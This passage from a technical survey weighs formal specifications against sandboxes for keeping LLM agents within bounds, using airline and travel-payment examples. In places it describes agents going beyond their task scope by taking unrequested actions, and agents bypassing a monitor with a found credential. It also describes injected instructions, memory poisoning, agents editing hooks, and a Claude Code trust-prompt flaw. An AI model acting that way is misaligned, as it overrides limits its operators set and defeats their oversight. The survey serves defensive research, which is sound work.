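A verified kernel could also justify an assumption in Moon and Varshney's theorem. Suppose the airline runs its agent's scripts in one seL4 process and the framework in another, and gives only the framework access to the network driver. On a processor for which seL4 has its full set of proofs, the scripts could not contact the booking service directly, and the framework's own proof would cover the requests it sends for the agent. The airline would still have to trust or verify the driver and ensure that the two proofs describe the same connection.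 It would also need more expertise than it would to use a container. Heiser acknowledges that seL4 is hard to use because it has no file system, networking or drivers of its own, though newer operating systems built on it supply some of these.

In this design, the isolation is a specification of which process may use which channel, and a proof shows that the kernel enforces it. Verification and isolation are therefore not strict alternatives. The airline would still have to put its 24-hour rule in the framework's policy.

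## Where a proved guarantee stops matching the world

A proof about an agent's actions shows that they follow a formal rule, given a formal description of the tools. Someone still has to check that the rule expresses what people want and that the description matches the real service. If either is wrong, an airline customer could lose her seat even though every step of the proof is correct.

### Correct proofs with bad outcomes

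Suppose a woman made a reservation for herself and her sister three hours ago. She writes that she can't travel and wants to cancel. The agent checks that nobody has flown and cancels the reservation, so her sister loses her seat too. Everyone wanted a cancellation to affect only the passengers who asked for it, but neither airline rule requires this, so both hold. The written policy may have the same gap, so this is not a translation error. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so an agent can satisfy it with an unusable trip. They suggest having a model search for compliant but absurd outcomes and show them to the parties before they sign.

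The description of a tool can also be wrong. Suppose that in the tool model a cancellation changes only one reservation, while the real service also releases the seat on a linked return flight. An agent can then give a proof, correct for the model, that the return booking survives. PC2's guarantee depends on the model including every state the tool can reach, so a designer who is unsure about linked bookings should include the possibility that a cancellation affects them.

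The system cannot verify some facts. Suppose an airline customer has insurance that covers cancellation for illness, and she says she is ill. A rule can require her statement, but the agent has no tool to check whether it is true. The airline can ask for a doctor's note, but the rule then concerns the note rather than her illness. Missing evidence causes a similar problem. If the agent finds no complaint in a mailbox, it can conclude that none is waiting only if the mail service keeps every message until the agent has processed it.

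### An old check

A fact can also become false after the agent checks it but before the agent acts. Suppose a customer booked RES456 this morning for a flight at 14:30.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:05 | The agent checks RES456, and the tool returns true because the customer has flown nothing |
| 14:06 | The customer says that she will think about it |
| 14:30 | The flight leaves with her on board |
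| 14:50 | She asks the agent, over the aircraft's Wi-Fi, to cancel |
| 14:51 | The agent cancels RES456 |

The flown-status formula allows this cancellation because it accepts a check of any age. The corrected version also accounts for later checks that returned false, but it still allows the cancellation because the agent never checked again.

One repair is a time limit. If c.t is the time in seconds at which the runtime sends call c, the formula becomes

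∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true ∧ c.t − c′.t ≤ 60

At 14:51 the check is 46 minutes old, so the monitor blocks the cancellation. A new check would return false.

The limit shortens the dangerous interval but doesn't remove it. The formula still holds if the agent checks 20 seconds before departure and cancels 10 seconds after departure. The airline could also require departure to be at least 10 minutes away at the time of the check. That prevents cancellations after departure if flights never leave early and the service carries out cancellations promptly.

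An atomic operation removes the interval between the check and the cancellation. The booking service would offer a tool that checks the flown status and cancels in one database transaction, during which no other program can change the record. Alternatively, the check could return the record's version number, and the service could refuse to cancel if that number has changed. Either fix requires the service's operator to cooperate. Both ensure only that the cancellation is consistent with the record, which can itself be out of date if gate staff upload boarding scans every ten minutes.

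### A proof that covers the delay

A PC2 proof has to cover a window of up to n control steps, during which the world may change. To state this formally, let Ctrl(u, s′) mean that one control step starting in state u may lead to state s′, including any changes that outsiders make meanwhile. Ciliberto and colleagues build up the possible changes over several steps:

D₀(s, s′) means s′ = s

Dₙ₊₁(s, s′) means Dₙ(s, s′) ∨ ∃u. Dₙ(s, u) ∧ Ctrl(u, s′)

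Dₙ(s, s′) therefore means that at most n control steps can lead from s to s′. For a call with input i, based on a view v, the delayed obligation is

∀s, s′. View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ∧ Dₙ(s, s′) ⇒ admissible(i, s′)

where every state is one in which the contract is active. The agent has to consider each state that fits what it saw, let up to n control steps pass in every way the model allows, and prove that the call is still admissible.

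Suppose the cancellation tool has the precondition that the customer has flown nothing, and the agent bases its request on a view from 14:20, which shows that she has flown nothing and that her flight leaves at 14:30. In the model, a control step lasts at most 30 seconds and flights never leave early. If the window is ten steps, the call starts by 14:25, so the obligation is true. A window of 30 steps makes it false, because the call could start as late as 14:35. Cancelling at 14:51 based on the check at 14:05 would require a window of at least 92 steps, for which no correct proof exists.

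The result depends on the assumption about departures. If the model allowed flights to leave at any moment, the agent could prove the obligation only for a window of zero steps, which leaves practically no time to write a proof. The window also counts steps rather than seconds, so the model has to limit how long a step can take. If the host may pause for up to a second between operations, the designer has to add that second to each step, so ten steps can take 310 seconds instead of 300.

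The Airlock also rejects a request if the agent has made another call since the view, because the obligation covers only control steps between the view and the request.

How long a checked fact remains useful depends on what can change it. Ciliberto and colleagues classify outside changes this way, and several of their categories apply to the airline:

| How the fact can change | Airline example | Response |
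|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot change it | The airline's protected list of refunds | Rely on it in later steps |
| The history only grows | "At 14:05, the customer had flown nothing" | Use it as a fact about the past |
| It changes at a known rate | The age of a booking | Leave a margin |
| It holds until a stated time | A fare that the airline has reserved for an hour | Finish in time, renew or release it |
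| It may change at any moment | A flight that bad weather could stop | Have a permitted next step for each outcome |

The original flown-status formula uses a fact about the past as if it were a fact about the present.

### A payment ledger

The state in a PC2 proof consists of records and readings, and the family that hired the travel agent cares about its money. To connect the two, Ciliberto and colleagues use a relation ρ(w, s), which means that state s is a valid description of world w. They then require two conditions. Fidelity means that ρ remains true whatever the tools, the control steps and outsiders do. Adequacy means that

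ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w)

so if the records are valid and satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the sense that the parties have defined.

Their main example is a ledger for an agent that pays merchants through a payment provider. Each payment uses an instruction with a spending limit, such as a single-use virtual card. The Airlock handles a payment in this order:

1. It adds an entry to its ledger with a new identifier j, the merchant and the amount.
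2. It asks the provider to issue an instruction with the same identifier, merchant and limit.
3. The merchant charges the card, perhaps days later.

For each identifier j, let rⱼ be the amount reserved in the ledger, uⱼ the limit that the provider has issued, and aⱼ the total that merchants have charged. The records are valid if

aⱼ ≤ uⱼ ≤ rⱼ for every j

and the contract requires the reservations to stay within the budget B. Adding up all the payments gives

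Σ aⱼ ≤ Σ uⱼ ≤ Σ rⱼ ≤ B

With the family's budget of 2,000 EUR, a session could look like this:

| Event | Reserved | Issued | Charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Airlock records 900 EUR for the first night | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| The provider issues the first card | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| The Airlock records 1,100 EUR for the other nights | 2,000 | 900 | 0 |
| The provider issues the second card | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
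| The first hotel charges 850 EUR | 2,000 | 2,000 | 850 |

The Airlock records each amount before the card exists because a merchant may charge a card as soon as it is created. If the ledger counted only receipts, the agent could obtain two cards with limits of 1,500 EUR before either hotel had charged anything. Recording first is safe, but it can leave money unusable. The first hotel charged 50 EUR less than its card's limit, and the agent cannot spend that 50 EUR elsewhere because the ledger never reduces an entry.

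The argument needs two conditions that the budget proof for an individual payment does not establish:

- **Reservation discipline.** Only the Airlock can ask the provider for an instruction, and it always records the entry first. Nobody removes or lowers an entry or changes an issued limit, and a repeated request uses the same identifier, so it does not create a second card.
- **Service condition.** The provider never lets the charges on an instruction exceed its limit, even with fees and retries, and accepts no charge without an instruction.

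Developers can verify the Airlock's code, and the operator can keep the provider's credentials where only the Airlock can use them. The service condition concerns a company that neither the family nor the travel agency controls, so they need evidence that it holds or have to accept the risk. If the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 10%, for example, the Airlock has to reserve 990 EUR for a 900 EUR card.

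The ledger must also be correct at the start, which is simple for a new account with no cards or charges. After the contract closes, the reservations still cover late charges as long as nobody can issue new instructions and the provider keeps to the existing limits. This holds even if the Airlock has stopped running.

The parties can agree in advance who pays for any loss if the provider breaks its limits, and set aside a deposit for that purpose, but this does not prevent the loss.

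A booking confirmation is harder to rely on than a card limit. Authentication shows that the booking service sent the confirmation, but the hotel may still give the room away, and the agent's fee depends on rooms the hotel still holds when the Airlock pays. If a confirmation expires at 18:00, a clock reading from 17:59 is not enough, because the payment may start after 18:00. The Airlock therefore needs an upper bound on the current time that includes any delay before the payment.

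### Judgements by an appointed model

The family and the travel agency have agreed to treat one model's hotel ratings as the truth. To book hotel h, the agent has to prove

rating(h) ≥ 7

where rating(h) is the number in the Airlock's records. The proof does not show that the family will like the hotel. Two companies that accept an arbitrator's decision as final are in a similar position, because the agreement settles their dispute even if the arbitrator is mistaken.

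The first rating must be final because a model's answers can vary. Suppose the model rates an unsuitable hotel 7 or higher one time in ten, and its answers are independent. The probability of at least one such rating in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The recorded answer applies only to the same hotel and the same evidence. An agent that chooses the photos and reviews could try again with a more flattering selection, and a hotel could write its description to sway the model's answer. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend specifying which evidence the model receives, limiting repeated attempts, and testing the model beforehand on borderline and adversarial examples. They have not evaluated how well these measures work.

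An appointed judge also brings a language model back into the trusted base. The family has to trust the model that rates the hotels, even though it doesn't have to trust the agent that books them, and the rating model reads text written by strangers. If an injected sentence in a review raises a hotel's rating to 8, the agent can correctly prove that the booking is allowed. This risk is probably acceptable for a hotel. For a large or irreversible payment, the design also allows the parties to appoint a human reviewer instead.

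### The objections to formal guarantees

Some AI safety proposals would use formal verification for far more than budgets and bookings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification in that model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans.

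Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, criticizes both proposals. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library for property-based testing, and says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches to AI safety. He makes three arguments against relying on it:

- **Model weights are too large to analyse.** Even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating its rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics but make the conclusions irrelevant to the program that runs.
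- **A world model only moves the problem.** Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Nobody knows what all human DNA does, so a proof that a new sequence is harmless would need biology that doesn't exist yet. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend the time examining specific threats directly.
- **Verified tools do not replace work on AI safety.** He supports using AI to write verified software, but expects machine learning to remain better at some tasks. He also points out that a tool becomes an agent once somebody asks it for the best next action and runs the answer in a loop.

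Guarantees about the physical world also depend on measurement and inspection. Even with a perfect model of the human body, predicting a virus's effect on a particular person would require accurate measurements of that person's body. A proof about a machine's design does not apply to a machine that the manufacturer built differently, so someone has to inspect the actual machine.

### The replies

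Defenders of formal methods answer that engineers can design systems whose important properties are easy to prove, instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. For example, a DNA synthesizer could refuse every sequence on a fixed list of pathogens, which requires comparing texts rather than simulating the human body. A proof that it always does so would rule out some known dangers, though it would not show that unlisted sequences are harmless.

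A proof also doesn't need to predict everything a system will do. Consider a mass m on an ideal spring with stiffness k. If x is its distance from the centre and v its speed, its energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

stays constant, so the mass never moves further than √(2E/k) from the centre. Nobody has to calculate its path to know this. The payment ledger works in a similar way, because it limits total spending without predicting what any hotel will charge. Both results depend on their assumptions. Somebody who pushes the mass can move it past the limit, and a provider that ignores card limits can exceed the budget. It is also far from clear that large neural networks have simple quantities of this kind that would limit their behaviour.

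*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a more ambitious reply, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps another within agreed limits. Existing models would help experts describe part of the world mathematically and then search for proofs. The proofs would put an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than rule it out, and a verified program would check them.

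The plan tried to avoid the problem of large weights by training or compressing a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. It also addressed three objections directly:

| Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who are not mathematicians can model systems such as power grids and epidemics |
| Training an AI system to meet such a specification would not be competitive | A trained controller that has proven probability limits and performs better in simulation than controllers without them |
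| Nobody would use such systems | One organization that uses one in its actual operations |

These demonstrations were goals, so the plan alone does not refute the objections. In an updated version, Dalrymple also said the programme would consider weaker evidence than proven bounds, namely probability estimates guaranteed to be correct only in the limit, provided that their training included adversarial tests. This makes the approach more practical but weakens the meaning of "guarantee".

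To address the concern about world models, the plan would have teams of people audit them. This is reasonable for systems that people understand well, such as a power grid. It would help much less with human biology, because the auditors would also lack the necessary knowledge.

### Which objections apply to tool calls

Rules about an airline agent's tool calls are much narrower than claims about a model's weights or human biology, and the objections affect them differently:

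| Objection | Rule about tool calls | Claim about weights or the physical world |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are too large | Does not apply, because the proof covers any output of the model | Applies to any proof about what the weights compute |
| The world model may be wrong | Applies to the descriptions of a few tools | Applies to everything that could cause the harm |
| Measurements may be missing | Applies to particular facts, such as boarding scans | May require detailed data about bodies or environments |
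| The proof may describe a different system | Applies, but operators can often check which software is running | Requires inspection of physical machines |
| Permitted actions may have unforeseen effects | Applies | Applies |

The objection about weights does not apply to Soteria, PC2 or the verified PocketFlow framework, because none of them proves anything about the model itself.

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a world model moves the problem, but the new problem can be much easier. In the ledger example, the question of whether the agent will overspend becomes whether the provider enforces card limits, which an operator can test and put in a contract with the provider. Examining specific threats, as he recommends, also helps in writing rules. Doshi and colleagues did this for their calendar agent when they turned possible losses into requirements.

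A proof about software can also fail to apply because an operator runs code other than what was verified, such as PocketFlow's original code. In PC2, the parties check the Airlock before they sign by using remote attestation, in which the hardware reports which software it is running. They still have to trust that hardware.

Unforeseen effects are hard to rule out even with narrow rules. Suppose the airline's agent may search the booking service, and searches change nothing in the tool model. The agent can prove that each search is allowed, but not that a series of searches won't trigger an unknown bug in the service's database, because the tool model doesn't include that bug. The airline could reduce this risk by allowing only searches for a reservation number in a fixed format, but somebody still has to test and patch the database.

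## How specifications and sandboxes compare and combine

A sandbox would not stop a harmful series of searches either, because the airline has to let its agent reach the booking service. For most other failures, the two methods differ more clearly:

| | Sandbox | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The files, network destinations, processes and credentials that any program can reach | The agent's tool calls, including their arguments, their order and where their data comes from |
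| What the operator must know in advance | Which resources the task needs | Which actions are allowed and what each tool does |
| What the operator trusts | The kernel or hypervisor, the proxy, the configuration and every allowed service | The monitor or proof checker, the rules, the tool descriptions and the isolation that closes other routes |
| Which failures are silent | A run without the sandbox, or harm through an allowed service | A wrong rule, a rule that never applies, or an effect outside the trace |
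| What it costs | Setting up each environment, and sometimes extra model steps | Hours of writing rules, blocked legitimate work, and extra model steps for plans or proofs |
| Whether it guarantees that the agent completes the task | No | No |

PC2 comes closest to guaranteeing completion. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that its contract can end in only two ways. Either the travel agency gets its fee after its agent has proved that the trip is arranged, or the family gets the fee back because the consulate refused the visa or the contract expired. The contract therefore protects the family's money but doesn't guarantee them a trip.

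### Why a check on actions needs isolation

Suppose the travel agency's agent could use the payment provider's credential directly, as well as through the Airlock. The Airlock's ledger contains one reservation of 900 EUR, which the hotel has charged in full. While the Airlock is running another call, the agent issues itself a card for 1,500 EUR, which a merchant also charges in full. The family has now paid 2,400 EUR on a budget of 2,000 EUR.

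Ciliberto and colleagues show that the designer cannot repair the proof by describing this action differently, because each description breaks something else:

- If the ledger still shows 900 EUR, it satisfies the contract but no longer describes the account.
- If the ledger changes to 2,400 EUR and the tool model leaves this change out, the accepted proofs covered too few outcomes.
- If the tool model includes the change, every call during which it could happen might break the budget. The agent can't prove that any such call is allowed, so the Airlock rejects them all.
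- If the designer decides that a ledger showing 900 EUR still counts as a valid description, valid records no longer imply that the family's money is safe.

If a designer tries to model everything an unrestricted agent might do, the gate will therefore block all useful work, yet the agent can still overspend by bypassing the gate. The only way to prevent this overspending is to take away the agent's credential.

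A flaw in the coding agent Claude Code allowed a check to fail this way. When a developer opens a project, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Rashidi confirmed in the US government's vulnerability database that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the developer had answered.

### What isolation has to guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues also define isolation precisely. At any moment during a tool call, the whole system has a configuration

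c = (w, s, r, u, a)

where w is the world, s the recorded state, r the internal state of the running tool, u that of the host software and a that of the agent. The protected part is κ(c) = (w, s, r). Isolation needs two conditions while the tool runs:

1. A step by the agent never changes the protected part. If the agent's step leads from c to c′, then κ(c′) = κ(c).
2. Changes by anyone else do not depend on the agent. Suppose c and d have the same protected part, and a step by the tool, the host or an outside service leads from c to c′. Then steps by those parties alone must be able to lead from d to some d′ with κ(d′) = κ(c′).

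The first condition alone is not enough. Suppose the airline's cancellation tool read the reservation number from a file in the agent's container. The agent could get a call approved for RES456 and then change the file to RES123 while the tool was starting. The first condition still holds because the agent edited only its own file, which isn't protected. The second condition fails because the tool's next step depends on that file. PC2 avoids this by fixing the input's value before the tool runs.

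If both conditions hold, one can remove the agent's steps from any run of a tool. The first condition ensures that those steps changed nothing protected, and the second ensures that everything else could still have happened without them. Anything that can happen to the world during a call could therefore also have happened with the agent frozen. So developers can justify their tool models without considering any agent, and the models remain valid when the operator switches to a more capable agent.

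### Why isolation needs rules about actions

A sandbox that lets the agent make eligible cancellations also lets it make forbidden ones, as with RES123. The same problem arises with a payment account, a mailbox, or a code repository where the agent must upload its work.

Narrower access helps in some cases. An agent that only answers questions about bookings can have a read-only credential. But if an agent's job is to change bookings, the operator still needs rules about which changes are allowed.

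Agents also misuse legitimate access when nobody is attacking them. Rashidi describes a benchmark of 500 scenarios, run about 7,500 times, that counts how often agents doing a harmless task take extra actions nobody requested. When the researchers removed the prompt's sentence stating the authorized scope, Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agents had permission to use everything they touched, so neither a sandbox with the same permissions nor a list of allowed tools would have stopped them. The operator would need rules written for the particular task, but none of the access-control papers Rashidi reviewed had tested whether such rules catch these actions.

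### Five failures at the airline

The airline could set up its agent in three ways:

- **Sandbox only.** The agent and its scripts run in a container that holds no passenger records and can reach only the booking service.
- **Specification only.** The agent runs on an ordinary company server, and a monitor checks its tool calls.
- **Both.** The agent runs in the container, whose only network route leads to the monitor. The monitor holds the credential for the booking service.

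| Failure | Sandbox only | Specification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels RES123, which the customer booked 26 hours ago | Not stopped | Stopped if the agent uses the cancellation tool | Stopped |
| The agent refunds $420 for RES456, which cost $180 | Not stopped | Stopped if the agent uses the refund tool | Stopped |
| A script opens the passenger records | Stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
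| A wrong rule allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a delay, when the policy allows $50 | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| A bug in the booking service pays a correct refund twice | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

With the specification alone, a script that finds the booking credential on the server can bypass the monitor and send the cancellation or the refund. Adding the container protects the passenger records and also prevents scripts from getting around the first two rules.

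The last two failures get through because every layer works as designed. For the duplicate refund, the monitor approves one correct call, the network carries it to a permitted destination, and the booking service issues the refund twice. The airline could find the duplicate by comparing its bank payments with its refund records. It is more likely to find the wrong compensation rule by testing it on labelled traces. A daily limit on refunds, enforced by the bank, would reduce the losses from both failures because it depends on neither the rule nor the booking service.

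### The case for isolation first

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* presents the views of the company's AI red team, which tests systems by attacking them. It concerns coding agents, which often run with all the permissions of the developer using them. The main danger is an injected instruction in something the agent reads, such as a repository or a proposed code change. The red team considers three controls mandatory:

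- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writes to files outside the project's workspace.
- Block writes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

The third control is needed because such files can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain events, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit a hook in its workspace can make a command run later without restrictions. NVIDIA therefore recommends that only the developer be able to change these files, by hand, and that the agent's software not offer an option to approve the agent's changes.

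The best argument for this position is that coding agents run arbitrary programs by design, and a monitor cannot follow them once they start. Attackers often exploit this by using an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Operating-system controls still apply. They also don't need a description of the task, so a company can use the same controls for thousands of developers.

The red team would still have a person approve each unusual request separately. To keep such requests rare, the list of permitted operations has to cover ordinary work.

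NVIDIA says that operating-system restrictions should make blocks on particular commands redundant, except as a backup for a badly configured sandbox. This is convincing when the harm is writing a file or opening a connection. It does not justify leaving out the airline's rules, and the guidance does not claim that it does, since it excludes risks from inaccurate or manipulated output and treats them as the user's responsibility.

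### The case for verification first

Ciliberto and colleagues observe that an agent becomes more useful as it gets more authority. An agent that can only make suggestions leaves the work to its user, so an operator who relies on reducing access gives up much of the benefit. The problem is worse when another company supplies the agent, because the client can't inspect it and its maker may have different interests. The client might be able to sue after a breach, but compensation can't undo every harm. They therefore argue that enforcement must prevent the breach, whatever the agent tries to do.

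For agents that spend money or send documents, this is the stronger argument, because dangerous and useful actions go through the same tool. AWS gives a more practical reason for putting authorization outside the agent. Its security blog describes a single checkpoint that the model cannot bypass and that people can audit separately from the application's code. The blog adds that this approach scales only if policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

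The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different agents and PC2 itself runs the agent in a sandbox. An operator who needs both should probably start by closing the routes around the monitored tools, since until then the rules constrain only an agent that happens to use those tools. The operator can then write rules for the few actions that can do serious damage.

### Products that combine the two

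Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, offers both specifications and sandboxes. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* states that each user session gets its own microVM with separate processing, memory and files. When the session ends, the service shuts down the microVM and clears its memory.

The rules belong to a separate component called the Gateway, which sits between the agent and its tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the Gateway intercepts each request and evaluates it against the operator's policies, which are written in Cedar. Once an operator attaches policies, the Gateway blocks every call that none of them permits. An operator can create a policy in four steps:

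1. The operator describes the rule in English or writes it directly in Cedar.
2. If the description is in English, the service drafts a Cedar policy.
3. The service validates the policy against a schema, a formal description of the available tools and their inputs, which AWS's *Schema constraints* says it generates automatically from the Gateway's list of tools.
4. Automated reasoning looks for policies that permit too much or too little.

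None of these steps guarantees that a policy means what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which only a user called John may process refunds, and only refunds of $500 or less. The printed code requires `context.input.amount < 500`, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is small and errs on the safe side, but schema validation would not catch it, because `<` and `<=` are both valid Cedar.

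AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that policies are enforced consistently on every action that goes through the Gateway. The microVM isolates each customer's session, but that alone does not force the agent to use the Gateway. If the operator gives the agent a credential for the booking service and a direct network route to it, the agent can cancel reservations without a policy check. The operator can test for this by trying to call the service directly from inside a session.

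AWS warns that a Gateway without permission to consult the policies will deny all tool calls, even those that a policy permits, which at least makes this configuration error easy to notice. GitLab, by contrast, lets work continue without protection by default when the sandbox is missing.

AgentCore can also give an agent full administrative rights on a rented virtual machine. Each machine serves only one session, so the agent still can't reach other sessions, but AWS makes the customer responsible for what the agent does there.

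Docker Sandbox and NVIDIA's NemoClaw take an existing agent and run it inside a restricted environment. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* reports a case study of NemoClaw and three other agents, in which several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. In all four, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input, so an attacker who takes over the input-processing code may be able to switch off the file access controls. A product can have both kinds of protection and still fail if the agent's process can interfere with them.

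### Why the published scores cannot be ranked

Researchers usually report one of four scores, and each has a different denominator:

| Score | What it counts | Out of | Why a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape rate | Runs in which the agent leaves its sandbox | Runs in the sandboxes that the testers built | The operator's sandbox may have other weaknesses |
| Attack success | Runs in which the attacker's goal is met | Attacked runs | The attacks may be weak, or the agent may do very little |
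| Conformance | Tasks without a violation | All tasks | The agent may do nothing, or the rules may be incomplete |
| Task success | Completed tasks | Attempted tasks | The agent may have broken rules along the way |

IsolateGPT's figures count attacks, for example, while Soteria's 100% conformance counts tasks with no attacker. Neither says which system would protect the airline better.

Evaluations define "attack success" differently. Many benchmarks would count persuading a model to write something forbidden. That was not enough at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking contest that Rashidi describes, where entries against coding agents had to cross a security boundary during ordinary use. Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three target products, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Cursor.

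Tian, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeClawBench*, measured how much the definition matters. They wrote 600 attack tasks, 100 for each of six types, such as injected instructions and false entries in an agent's memory. They then scored five models in three ways:

1. A language model judged whether the agent's answer accepted the attacker's goal.
2. An audit examined the accepted cases for evidence of harm, such as a revealed secret or a commitment to an unsafe action.
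3. In a separate run, the agent had working tools in a sandbox, and a program checked whether it had caused harm there, for instance by deleting a file or sending an email.

Without any added defence, the results as a share of the 600 tasks were:

| Model | Accepted the attack | Evidence of harm in the answer | Harm in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
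| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.5% | 22.2% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2% | 29.8% | 11.3% |
| All five | 28.0% | 16.8% | 4.1% |

A report could therefore give the attack success rate for these models as 28%, 17% or 4%, depending on the measure. The models' ranking also changes, with Qwen3.6-Plus second worst by the first measure and second best by the last.

The choice of measure also affects how good a defence looks. Adding one set of instructions to the prompt lowered the rate of accepted attacks by about two-thirds, from 28.0% to 9.1%, but lowered harm in the sandbox by only about 39%, from 124 to 76 cases out of 3,000.

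Human reviewers checked a sample of 240 cases and judged that the agent had accepted the attacker's goal in 147 (61.3%), but they found evidence of harm in only 63 (26.3%). Tian and colleagues chose the sample to include many cases on which the measures disagreed, so these percentages do not estimate how often either outcome occurs. They do show that totals for the same cases differ greatly depending on whether reviewers look for acceptance of the attacker's goal or evidence of harm.

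The study also reports that 291 of the 347 harms in the sandbox, or 83.9%, involved tasks where the same model under the same instructions had passed the first test. This does not show that the judge missed most of the danger, because the two results come from separate runs with different tools and prompts, as Tian and colleagues stress. The models also passed the first test in 84.7% of all cases, so 83.9% is roughly the share one would expect if the two results were unrelated. The harm rate was 3.05% where the model had failed the first test and 2.86% where it had passed. An agent's stated response to an attack was thus a poor predictor of what it did with working tools.

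### A test of the combination

None of the papers in Rashidi's 2026 review avoids these problems by testing both methods together. He sorted 39 papers on the security of coding agents into 17 categories. Five papers propose ways to isolate an agent, and six, including the FORGE paper, propose ways to control its permissions. None of the eleven tests its method against one from the other group on a shared benchmark. Papers that propose defences also don't use the attacks that other researchers have collected, such as those that defeated most lists of forbidden commands. The review has a single author and its search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed a comparison, but the gap is plausible because the two groups rarely cite each other.

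Rashidi suggests testing a few methods from each group against the same attacks, such as those in SandboxEscapeBench, to find out whether they are substitutes or complements. That benchmark would favour isolation because it tests container escapes, which an agent can carry out without making a forbidden tool call. A fair test would also include forbidden actions that an agent can take without escaping, such as issuing a prohibited refund.

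It also needs a factorial design, in which researchers run the same model on the same tasks with neither protection, with each one alone, and with both. With invented figures, the share of runs that end in harm might be:

| | Rules not enforced | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 30% | 18% |
| Sandbox | 20% | 5% |

Here the sandbox alone prevents harm in 10 percentage points of runs and the rules alone in 12, but together they prevent it in 25. If h₀₀ is the rate of harm with neither protection, h₁₀ with the sandbox, h₀₁ with the rules and h₁₁ with both, the extra benefit of combining them is

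G = h₁₀ + h₀₁ − h₀₀ − h₁₁

which is 20 + 18 − 30 − 5 = 3 points. If G is negative, the two protections partly prevent the same failures. If it is zero, their benefits simply add up. The argument about closed routes predicts a positive G when the agent can run scripts that bypass the monitor, and a G near zero when it cannot. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment without the script tool.

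The details would affect how much such a test can show:

- **Prompt.** All four groups should have the rules in the prompt, so that any difference comes from enforcement.
- **Scoring.** A program should check the final state of files, bookings and payments, as in *SafeClawBench*. Scoring with the formulas that the monitor enforces would make the monitor look perfect.
- **Ordinary tasks.** Every group also needs tasks without an attack, to measure how much legitimate work each protection prevents and how much time and money it adds.
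- **Containment.** The groups without a sandbox should run on disposable machines with invented records and no route to real services.
- **Sample size.** If the true rates were those in the table and the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for G would extend about 3 points either way with 2,400 runs in each group. Smaller studies could miss the effect, though comparing the same tasks across groups should reduce the number needed.

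Researchers could then repeat the test with a deliberate fault in one protection, such as an open network route (as in some of the 2026 laboratory incidents) or a rule that permits too much. They could measure how much of the resulting harm the other protection prevents.
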